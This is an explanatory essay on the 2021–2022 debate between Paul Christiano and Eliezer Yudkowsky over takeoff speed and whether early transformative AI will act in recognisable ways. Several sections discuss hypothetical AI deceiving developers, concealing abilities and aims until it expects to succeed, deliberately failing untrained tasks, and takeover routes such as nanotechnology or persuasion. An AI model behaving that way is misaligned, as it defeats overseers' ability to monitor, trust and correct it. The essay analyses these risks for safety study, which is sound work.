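# Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether the first transformative AI will act in ways people can foresee

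## The question, and the conversations of 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers intend. Both men think a failure of alignment could be catastrophic, but they disagree about what people will see beforehand.

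The dispute is mainly about the first transformative AI systems, meaning the first to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. They might act through research, coding, trade or persuasion, which informed people could anticipate or would at least recognise. They might instead use a strategy that nobody had imagined. This report calls an action legible if it works by recognisable means, though the term is not Christiano's. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently capable AI would win by means people could not foresee or understand. Christiano accepts that this may be true of a later superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. But he expects the first transformative systems to do familiar kinds of work, after weaker systems have visibly done something similar. Each man published a numbered list of his views in June 2022, but they had already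 set out most of their disagreement in the autumn of 2021.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A novice playing a strong chess engine can be nearly certain of losing but can hardly predict the engine's moves. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making the same moves. So when its programmers built a machine that was better at chess than they were, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, though they still knew it would play to win.

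A thought experiment separates these two kinds of knowledge. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. Another player then takes Deep Blue's place and picks moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she infers that she missed something, whereas if the random player makes it, she infers that it was a blunder.

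Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, generalised the novice's predicament by calling an agent cognitively uncontainable, relative to us, when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot consider all of a chess engine's strategies within the game, but knows that it will not physically disturb the board. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basics. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we lack and we would not recognise its plan as a winning one even if we saw it. Yudkowsky's example is a person of the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. Running river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because they lack the physics that explains why it works.

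He added that an agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are overall, if it searches among the kinds of options that people handle badly. This complicates both men's positions. A fairly limited early AI could do something nobody had thought of, which counts against any simple promise that its actions will be legible. But an AI's ability to surprise people is, by itself, poor evidence that it could defeat anyone.

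Chess shows that uncontainable agents can exist, but not whether an AI will become uncontainable in the real world before AI begins to transform it or only some time after.

### "Takeoff Speeds"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to far exceeding human ability. How long it lasts depends a good deal on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. If AI goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in a few days, people never get to watch a system of intermediate ability at work. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with Yudkowsky arguing for a sudden explosion ("foom") and Hanson against.

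Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. That slightly worse AI would still transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

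Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because this would be the fastest growth in history. World output has lately grown by 3 or 4 per cent a year, which doubles it in about twenty years, while doubling it in four takes about 19 per cent a year. Christiano pointed out that AI would have a larger effect on the world before superintelligence in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

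The objection Christiano took most seriously was an analogy with evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but have had almost none of humans' effect on the planet, so an AI slightly worse than a transformative one might also be nearly useless. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI systems for it.

### Yudkowsky's running reply

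On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read the essay, typing his reactions as he went, then argued with Christiano until after midnight. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he granted almost at once that there would of course be precursors, just as the nuclear pile in Chicago was not quite critical an hour before it went critical. But he rejected the step from "almost the same technology" to "almost the same effect". His main case was humans and chimps, which he thought Christiano had explained away. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimp-like brain produced something that could go on to build nuclear plants.

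They also discussed self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A difference of a fifth of one per cent in this factor can decide whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After ten thousand generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown to about 22,000 times its starting size.

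His remarks on concealment bear more directly on how an AI would behave than either of these points. He allowed that before there is an AI that can hide its actions completely from its programmers, there will be one that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean, perhaps only two hours earlier. But that AI will not act, because it does not want to get caught. Its ability to deceive may grow smoothly while it continues to behave well until it expects to get away with everything, so nobody learns anything from the earlier AI.

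In the conversation that followed, Christiano maintained that any AI able to end the world would have predecessors capable of "practically the same thing". If some system can improve itself to dominance in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have become dominant first. He expected people and AI together to reach a point where they make progress twice as fast as people alone, with the pace doubling again in perhaps six months, and again in three. If the doublings take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, they all fit inside two years, so the gradual change he described would still be fast. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and asked why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds.

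This answers the argument about self-improvement better than the one about concealment, because Christiano was talking about what earlier systems could do and Yudkowsky about what they would let people see. Still, concealment removes every warning only if each of the weaker systems is shrewd enough to know that it would fail. One that misjudges its chances gets caught. Yudkowsky's own sketch includes a warning of this kind, in which a lesser AI partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would mark as bad. He expected the operators either to congratulate themselves on a well-behaved system or to be alarmed, try to align it and fail, while somebody else pressed on. In that case, his pessimism depends on what people do with a warning rather than on their not getting one.

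Yudkowsky also expected the world to look ordinary until late for a reason that had little to do with AI: he thought regulation keeps most clever inventions out of the economy. People can already design a vaccine in a day, but they then spend years getting permission to sell it. He thought the company that ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators approved it. He summed up his expectation as growth of 5 per cent a year until everybody falls over. Christiano found it hard to believe that every country would turn down better factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors at once. Regulation matters as much to whether change is visible before the end as anything the two said about algorithms, because a strong AI that nobody is allowed to use would have little effect on economic statistics.

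### AlphaGo, the Wright Flyer and the bomb

Much of the rest was about precedents. Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a jump that should have shocked gradualists. A week after the first conversation, the two resumed with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In that transcript (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Christiano tried to measure the jump.

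Go programs had gained roughly one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. Christiano put an early AlphaGo four or five stones above the programs of four years before, which is close to trend. At first he judged its successor, AlphaZero, to be about five years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated in Elo points, the usual rating scale for such games. AlphaZero stood some 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and the old pace was about 200 a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in five. Allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, and agreed that ten is "a lot bigger than 5". Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have chosen to measure in stones in hindsight to make progress look smooth; Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. When Christiano asked him to sketch the strength of chess engines over time, Yudkowsky guessed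 that there were jumps for Deep Blue and for DeepMind's programs, and said that he held no strong opinion.

Christiano argued that a large laboratory had been able to leap ahead in Go because hardly anyone had spent money on it and the work had been left to lone programmers. He did not expect the same with transformative AI, because by then companies would have spent hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on the technology and taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky thought this was not how the world works. He said inventors often succeed away from the crowded centre of a field, and that the Wright brothers accounted for a tiny share of all spending on travelling machines. He thought a trillion dollars could go into AI while the system that ends the world is "a weird prototype off to one side".

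The Flyer is a better example for Christiano than Yudkowsky allowed. As Christiano said, it had to get much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry that many people were watching. The atomic bomb is a harder case for him, and he called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. But he noted that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in the country that was outspending the others on weapons. One might add that the bomb, though sudden, was foreseeable. Physicists had grasped the principle well before 1945, and Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt about it in 1939. Whether a takeoff would be fast is a separate question from whether people could understand it, and most of the evidence the two men traded in 2021 concerns speed.

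When pressed about the bomb, Yudkowsky said he did expect AI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, and that this was why it worried him more. Christiano did not dispute this, but he wanted Yudkowsky to draw some prediction from it that people could check before the end of the world.

### Why they found so little to bet on

Since the first night, Christiano had been asking Yudkowsky to name in advance an event that would surprise gradualists, if he was going to say that events kept surprising them. Christiano offered to bet on almost any topic in AI, science or technology.

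They looked for a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve a little at a time, and make coding much faster well before anything catastrophic happened. He guessed they would be worth under $10 million a year at first, doubling every year after. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He could imagine betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve, but Christiano did not consider that a bet, because only big upward jumps would surprise him. They also had no shared unit of measurement, and when Christiano spoke of the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be.

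A bet was hard to find partly because of Yudkowsky's theory. He claimed to know more about where AI ends up than about how it gets there, and he compared the path to turbulence in the lower atmosphere. In the comments he described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. In both stories, AI could follow the existing trend for the next few years. The predictions diverge late, and if Yudkowsky won a bet on the final period, he would have no use for the winnings because the world would be ending.

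That is a fair account of why the bets failed, but Christiano pointed out that if two theories predict the same near-term events, those events cannot later count in favour of either one over the other. Yudkowsky could still be right about the last stage, but in 2021 he had to defend that view by argument, because examples like AlphaGo could not support it.

### The Olympiad bet

They did find one clear disagreement in November 2021. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students face six very hard problems over two days. Christiano (2022) recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave a more than 16 per cent chance. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the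 hardest problem, by default the sixth.

Christiano spelled out the conditions on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, as the students do. It could write ordinary or formal proofs but would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the questions, or run a hundred separate attempts and report the best. Yudkowsky's wording, that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, had been looser.

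The difference in wording turned out not to matter, and Christiano conceded. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in July 2025 Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded it. OpenAI announced the same score, graded by three former medallists. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that neither model solved the sixth problem and that traders on prediction markets had thought a gold unlikely that year.

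Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit Yudkowsky would gain if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned one bit, the base-two logarithm of two. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. He had also written that a gold would raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Yet he thought the bet bore little on the deeper questions, since few people had invested in theorem proving and there was little trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) made even the mathematics look less dramatic, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do.

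The bet settles almost nothing about whether people can foresee how an AI will act. It was about when an AI would reach a standard in a contest whose rules define winning. Many people misjudged the date, but the AI's methods could still be understood. The IMO's president reported that graders found Google's proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. However, proofs must be clear and precise to earn marks, and an AI acting in the world at large doesn't have to meet that requirement.

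### Warnings, experiments and help

After reading the transcripts, one commenter asked why the debate mattered. Both men think misalignment is a serious danger. They seem to differ only about what the world will look like shortly before the end, and it was hard to see what either would start doing differently if the other persuaded him.

A reply in the same thread gave an answer that makes sense of the dispute. If Yudkowsky is right, people never get a long period of working with weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one, so they have to foresee the danger from theory alone and get the engineering right without the failures engineers usually learn from. If Christiano is right, early systems fail in ways people can study, and some of those failures are bad enough to change the minds of governments and companies. Researchers can also test an alignment method on this year's model and see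 whether it still works on the next.

The weaker systems might also help, since an AI that speeds up research in general can speed up research on alignment. People can check its output as long as it works by means they understand. The order of events that Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating affects how much of this help arrives before the danger, and who should get money and attention now. If Yudkowsky is right, a small group may build the decisive system from an idea it hasn't shared, so secrecy matters a lot and there is little time to recruit. If Christiano is right, large companies will probably build it in a way everyone can see coming, so agreements between those companies or rules from their governments could influence its development.

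## June 2022: Yudkowsky's argument that people could not foresee the AI's plan

On 5 June Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (2022), which gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of problems people can, will kill everyone. He introduced it as a poorly organised list of rants, and its points about foresight are scattered. Together they make the argument that if an AI is strong enough to decide the world's future, people can't guess its plan beforehand, can't check the plan even if they see it, and won't have been warned by the behaviour of earlier systems.

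### Checking a plan

Yudkowsky argues in point 28 that people can't foresee everything the AI might do, just as a chess novice can't list everything a stronger player might do. He adds in point 29 that the AI's output, such as a design or a piece of advice, takes effect in a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading it whether the results will be good.

Point 30 builds on both. For an AI to do something people can't do themselves, it must know something they don't, namely that a certain series of actions leads to the result. People still lack that knowledge when they have to judge the AI's plan. Yudkowsky concluded that if people can work out all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. He thought people could not first check a plan powerful enough to save the world and then carry it out safely.

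This argument moves rather quickly from finding a plan to checking one. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. Eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind judged Yudkowsky's whole list that August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). One of them rejected point 30, arguing that checking is easier than finding. However, plans for the real world usually lack the fixed test for a right answer that arithmetic has.

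In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2026) thought point 30 was plainly wrong about the models of April 2026. The models were much better than lc at finding security flaws in software, but lc would have understood almost everything they did if they had narrated it. They did better because they could read all the code and quickly try dozens of unusual cases without getting tired. So an AI can outdo a person without using any fact that the person doesn't know.

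A commenter defended Yudkowsky with the example of an AI that designs tiny machines to destroy computer chips. People might understand the design in principle but need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only the chips, and not the AI's off switch or human beings. The reasoning seems right to me, because it is much easier to follow the work of an AI that explains itself honestly than to check a plan whose author may want to mislead you.

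Point 31 deals with an AI that wants to mislead people. If it understands its situation, it can choose what to show them, including how clever it seems, so they can't rely on watching it to learn anything it might want to hide. *Context disaster*, an article on the same problem, includes Yudkowsky's example of a con man. Somebody has promised you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test them by asking for five-dollar bills, and you get them. An altruist and a con man would both hand over the bills, so you learn almost nothing from the test. If you thought there was one chance in ten that the person was a con man, you should still think so.

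The con man can succeed without superhuman ability if he has a good idea of what his victim hopes to see. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people might get evidence in other ways, for instance by monitoring an AI's thoughts and recording its first intention to hide them before it can do so. But in point 33 he argued that those thoughts would be utterly alien. Even if people could see past the numbers inside GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, he expected that little of what they found would translate into human thinking. The DeepMind researchers were divided on this, and one thought that AIs and people would probably arrive at similar concepts. In any case, an AI that thinks differently from people can still do work they recognize, as a chess engine does when it plays chess.

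### The air conditioner

In point 36, Yudkowsky returns to the air conditioner, this time shown to somebody in the thirteenth century. Even with the complete and correct design, they can't tell why the air comes out cold. The machine compresses a gas, which heats up and releases that heat outdoors, then expands, cools and absorbs heat from the room. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the tenth century, lists some of what the viewer would have to learn, including how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

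Yudkowsky used the example to argue that people can't safely confine a strong AI while talking to it. He thought people understand their own minds about as poorly as people in the thirteenth century understood heat. Optical illusions and hypnosis already have surprising effects, and an AI might discover others. People could then read its messages without understanding why they worked. The argument is weaker where people know the rules well. *Strong uncontainability* concedes that ordinary chemistry should offer no way of making gold out of lead, however intelligent the chemist.

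The thirteenth-century viewer could not have predicted the design or judged whether it would work. But they would see somebody building a machine and fixing it to a house, and they would understand "to cool the room" as a reason. Similarly, people might not understand an AI's experiments but could still see that it was running a laboratory, and could decide whether to let it continue. Yudkowsky's example supports his claim that people can't predict or evaluate the plan, but it gives much less reason to think they wouldn't recognise the kind of activity.

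The air conditioner example also depends on a very large gap in knowledge rather than intelligence, since people in the thirteenth century had much the same brains as people today. The physics behind the air conditioner came from centuries of experiments that other people could read about and repeat. To gain a similar lead, an AI would have to make many discoveries without people learning of them. Yudkowsky thought this possible because a much smarter mind could learn from far less evidence. An AI that was only somewhat better than human scientists and worked alongside them would teach them its physics as it made discoveries.

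### The nanotechnology story

Point 2 contains the most concrete scenario in the list. In it, an AI with internet access gets unwitting help to build molecular machinery, then kills everyone at once before they know there is a conflict. Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model", reasoning that if a human can think of one way to win, something much smarter can find a way at least as good. He wasn't forecasting that an AI would choose the method in the scenario.

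A real AI would probably do something else, but this doesn't count against the scenario, which is only a lower bound. The scenario would fail if the technology couldn't work, because a lower bound has to be attainable. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) examines that possibility. Yudkowsky's broader claim could still hold if the scenario failed. One of the DeepMind researchers doubted his mechanism but thought that an AI confined to text might take over by advising many people who tended to defer to it, if nobody was careful enough.

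In both versions, the AI does things that people would recognise: it sends messages, gives advice, and persuades or pays somebody to do a job. People would not see what these actions were for, so an AI could use ordinary means, at least at first, and still take everyone by surprise.

### Why he expected little useful warning

Yudkowsky agreed that people can learn from weaker systems, but he expected them to miss the lessons that matter most. In point 12 he argued that greater intelligence opens up new options, which can create new problems. *Context disaster* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, its best method is to make people happy, so it does well in tests. Once it can build tiny molecular smiley faces, which serve its goal better, it wipes out humanity to make them. Its goal is the same throughout, and it need not have deceived anyone.

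In point 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that about half of the problems a superintelligence would pose will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive their programmers. Deception is one of these problems, and he made clear that he was placing it about halfway through the order in which they appear only because he had no other information. The estimate also implies that the other half would appear before deception does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to guess which ones to provoke and find solutions that still worked on a far more capable system.

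In point 14, Yudkowsky argued that an AI can seriously consider overthrowing its makers only once it expects to succeed and sees little to gain from waiting another month. Researchers can simulate that choice and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards better scores, to discourage the wrong answer. He expected this to produce shallow patches that would fail in a superintelligence. Two of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed that the real situation would arise only when it was already dangerous, but thought people could still create or study useful versions of it beforehand.

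These points matter so much to Yudkowsky because of what he called, in point 3, the first critical try, which is the first time people operate an AI so capable that it kills everyone if they have failed to align it, so they can't correct the mistake and try again. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, which would mean this try hasn't happened yet.

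The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He pointed out that the first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, because you won't learn from your mistake if it contains deadly poison. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, after practising under similar but less dangerous conditions. Having only one try is therefore much more worrying if work on weaker AIs can't teach people enough. Yudkowsky gives his reasons for thinking that it can't in points 12 to 14.

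### The pivotal act

Using only AIs whose plans people can check would avoid much of this, but Yudkowsky argued in point 6 that somebody has to perform a pivotal act, a large action that uses AI to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. A cautious developer who builds a weak system doesn't remove the danger, because a reckless one can build a stronger system soon afterwards. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. His usual example of a pivotal act was burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and that the example slightly overestimated the power required.

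In point 7 he argued that no weak AI could stop every other AI project. If people knew how to do that, they could do it now without waiting for AI. The AI must therefore work out something that people can't, and in point 30 he argued that they won't be able to check it. He considered only very powerful systems because he thought weaker ones could not end the danger, even if they might be easy to understand.

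The pivotal act was one of the points the DeepMind researchers disputed most. They agreed that something must end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people had to do it with a single act. AI might instead help people write better regulations, explain the risks or improve alignment methods. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He wanted humanity to make a large change of course, but did not want a single person, institution or AI to bring about the whole change.

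If many smaller contributions can add up to enough, people may be able to check each one, and the AIs that matter need not be incomprehensible. Yudkowsky doubted that such contributions would add up. He wrote that letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Whether regulation could stop that company depends at least as much on governments as on AI.

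### How large a lead the argument needs

Much of the argument applies to any agent with a modest advantage, such as a slightly better chess player. Nobody can trace every effect of a new law, and ordinary con men deceive intelligent people. AIs that are no smarter than we are may therefore both surprise and deceive us.

Defeating all of humanity takes much more. The world's complexity also hinders the AI, which can misjudge a plan whose effects nobody fully understands. To be confident of winning on its first attempt, against people who could study its plan and still not see the danger, it would need a lead closer to the one in the air conditioner example. *AGI Ruin* describes such an AI as "powerful" or as having "sufficiently high" abilities, but doesn't specify how high. lc complained that most of the argument depends on vague terms like these.

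How long it takes an AI to gain that lead is therefore crucial. In *The Problem*, a later statement, MIRI argued that AI is unlikely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists. It also expected weak AIs to be worse than people at some things and far better at others. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, listed what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions they had not settled.

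If that period lasts for years, the weaker systems Christiano had in mind may transform the world first. Yudkowsky's points can't rule this out, because they are about powerful AI and not the systems that come before it.

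## June 2022: Christiano's answer, and the replies to it

On 19 June, two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He warned that he had mostly stated the disagreements without argument. He never set out in one place how he expected the first transformative AI to behave, but about eight of his points together give a fairly definite picture.

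In disagreement 23, Christiano made a complaint that applies to most of what he disputed about the end of the world. He wrote that Yudkowsky keeps identifying things that matter in the long run and "flatly asserting that they are relevant in the short term". Disagreement 23 itself was about the narrower question of whether early AIs would cooperate by reading one another's code. Christiano thought these AIs would be too messy for that and would have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do.

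### The systems that come first

Disagreement 2 is about an AI that can easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone. Christiano agreed that things would go as Yudkowsky described if somebody were "magically given" such an AI and failed to align it. He thought this very unlikely in practice, because by the time such an AI existed, other AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He was applying the argument of "Takeoff Speeds" to Yudkowsky's scenario.

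Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that the weaker AIs would avoid showing what they could do. Christiano replies in Disagreement 3 that training prevents this. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and gradient descent selects against holding back because holding back lowers a model's score. He concludes that people will see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machinery.

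That deals with hidden abilities better than with hidden aims. An AI could show everything it knows about chemistry and still conceal what it would do if it had the chance to take over. Christiano accepted, in agreement 15, that beyond some level of ability AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, since doing well preserves their influence. He answered in disagreement 16 that researchers can study deception before it becomes deadly. Deception alone would kill them if they failed to solve it, but solving it would let them see and study the problems it had been hiding.

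Several readers doubted that training would remove concealment. One commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* pointed out that gradient descent is far from a perfect optimiser. The commenter thought that if AIs can hide things from it at all, this is probably because a very large share of powerful AIs find hiding useful, which leaves few honest ones to select. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, later noticed a gap in the argument. Developers may train an AI where data is plentiful and then use it where data is scarce. For example, a company might train an AI on millions of programming exercises and then ask it whether another AI is safe. The AI could fail at the second kind of task on purpose, because training never scored it there.

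The commenter who doubted gradient descent also doubted that people would recognise the last safe system as a warning. It might look no more alarming than earlier advances, since nobody knows which ability will be the dangerous one, and particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. Christiano has no real answer to this. He argues that a slightly less impressive system will come first, but people could watch that system at work without knowing how little time was left. He came close to saying so in agreement 2, where he expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.

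### The nanotechnology story retold

Christiano did not write a rival version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, but his points suggest roughly how it would go.

A company wants to build molecular machines but has no AI that can design them from scratch, so it uses AIs trained on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, such as predicting a molecule's shape, writing simulation code or finding the fault in a failed experiment. Thousands of copies work alongside a large human staff. At first people set the goals, run the laboratory and decide which results to trust, but they hand over more of this work as the AIs improve. Rival companies do the same. The first machines are crude, and specialists everywhere know about them.

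By the time a single AI could design the whole machine alone, either the earlier AIs did what their owners wanted, or some of them were misaligned and already strong enough to take over. In the first case, the new AI faces people who already understand a good deal about molecular machines and have capable AIs of their own. In the second, people lost control before anyone finished the machine, perhaps to something as ordinary as armed robots, which Christiano mentions as one thing that could speed up a coup.

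Another commenter argued that this undermines Yudkowsky's original story, because the first AI able to attempt a takeover shouldn't be vastly smarter than the job requires. Yudkowsky would need either a weaker attacker or a world in which people had already aligned AIs almost as strong as the attacker, and the commenter found both less frightening than nanobots. Others were not reassured. The commenter who had worried about missed warnings took the nanobots as a metaphor and had always been afraid of the boring methods.

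The hopeful branch also depends on people using the AIs they have. Christiano argued in disagreement 5 that nobody needs a pivotal act, partly because aligned AIs can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned one might have used to grow explosively. He meant, roughly, easy opportunities such as computers that anyone could break into. A reply listed opportunities that people would leave open. They may not trust even a well-behaved AI to guard their nuclear weapons. The only good defence against self-copying machines might be other self-copying machines, which governments might never release because they would cross borders and harm wildlife. An unaligned AI would have no such scruples and could choose whichever attack was hardest to defend against.

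### Small tasks and cheap labour

Yudkowsky had argued in point 11 of his list that developers can't train an AI on millions of safe tasks and then have it safely build nanotechnology. In disagreement 15, Christiano replied that this ignores the kind of system people are likely to build. He said early transformative AIs would probably learn small tasks with short feedback loops, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects that would involve many people at first and become more automated over time.

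One commenter thought Christiano had misread point 11, and that Yudkowsky meant an AI trained on easy tasks will either be too weak to develop nanotechnology or have picked up a general core of intelligence, in which case it will kill you once you set it to work on nanotechnology. On that reading, the two disagree about whether a very hard project needs a single mind that understands all of it. Human engineering suggests that it often doesn't. Nobody could design every part of an airliner, and companies build airliners by dividing the work and testing the pieces. Somebody still has to know how the pieces fit, but Christiano expected AIs to take over more of that job too.

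Disagreement 22 comes closest to the question of whether people will recognise what an AI is doing. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was "wildly overconfident" that AIs would be very alien and know many things that people don't. He argued that an AI might learn much of how to think by predicting what humans write. Even if its mind turned out very different, it might gain most of its scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise as science.

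Above all, he thought AIs would have huge advantages from being fast and cheap, even without deeper understanding. If a thousand copies of an AI each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do ten thousand days' work, or about 27 years' worth, in one day, even if no copy knew anything that a good human researcher doesn't. Labour on that scale could transform the world while the AIs were still worse than people in many important ways.

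He originally added that such AIs would make human contributions to alignment obsolete. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else called that "a pretty high bar" and was not confident that AIs would clear it before they had superhuman understanding of the world. Christiano replied that his claim was incorrect, and struck out the words. He still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with people's, but he now expected people to have something to add because their strengths differ from the AIs'.

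The retraction doesn't change the forecast about the economy, since AI can transform the world without replacing every human researcher. But it weakens the reassurance many readers would take from that forecast. If the AIs that change the world still need people's help with alignment, progress on alignment may fall behind everything the AIs can speed up by themselves.

### Copying human thought

Whether an AI's work stays recognisable depends partly on how it was trained. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody can train a powerful AI by having it imitate human thoughts, because too much of human thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but far from obvious. In disagreement 20 he wrote that five years of progress in language models had moved him closer to 50-50 on whether the method would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives.

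In the comments, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky had meant only that imitation fails as a way of making AI safe. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that you can certainly train powerful systems by imitation, but that in the limit you get a "mesa-optimizer", a system inside the model that pursues its own goals and works out how to imitate people as a spy works out how to pass for a local.

Christiano accepted that this could happen and asked when. He distinguished models that solve problems because they copy people who solve problems from models that copy people because they are already good at solving problems and apply that ability to copying. He thought the language models of 2022 were clearly of the first kind, because it was much easier to get useful problem-solving from them by having them imitate a person at work than by setting up a problem they had to solve to predict what a person would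 do. He took each stronger model of the first kind as weak evidence that the shift to the second would come later than Yudkowsky expected, and he invited Yudkowsky to make predictions.

A third participant argued that the change had to come before an AI could work out facts about the human brain from the brain's wider setting, such as its evolutionary history, but couldn't turn the idea into a milestone anyone could check. So the discussion established that both men believed in the same two kinds of system, but it did little to settle when the change would come.

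### Self-improvement without a threshold

In disagreement 4, Christiano repeated his view from 2021 that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is not a special threshold. He added that AIs would most likely improve AI by doing research and development in much the way people do. In disagreement 7, he said AIs would contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

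Kosoy wasn't sure that AI research and alignment research would speed up together. Developers may find it much easier to define success precisely, and so to generate training data, for AI research than for alignment. They can score a new training method by how well the resulting model does on a test, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would betray its owners.

She also attacked the claim about thresholds, using a model that Christiano had once favoured. He had suggested that the level of AI ability, *x*, might grow at a rate proportional to its square, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises smoothly and becomes infinite at time *T*. On this curve, the time left before *T* always equals the current level divided by the current rate of growth.

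Kosoy proposed that there may be two such curves. On the first, AI helps with research in mundane ways, for instance by providing better tools. The second belongs to AI designed from the ground up to improve itself, which starts out worse but climbs more steeply. When the second curve overtakes the first, ability suddenly starts growing faster, though its level doesn't jump. If the old curve would have taken ten more years to reach a given level, and the new one is ten times as steep where they cross, it will take only one. Anyone extrapolating from the old curve would be right about every system up to the crossing but badly wrong about what followed. Kosoy said her theoretical work favoured this picture, though it leaves open how much steeper the second curve would be.

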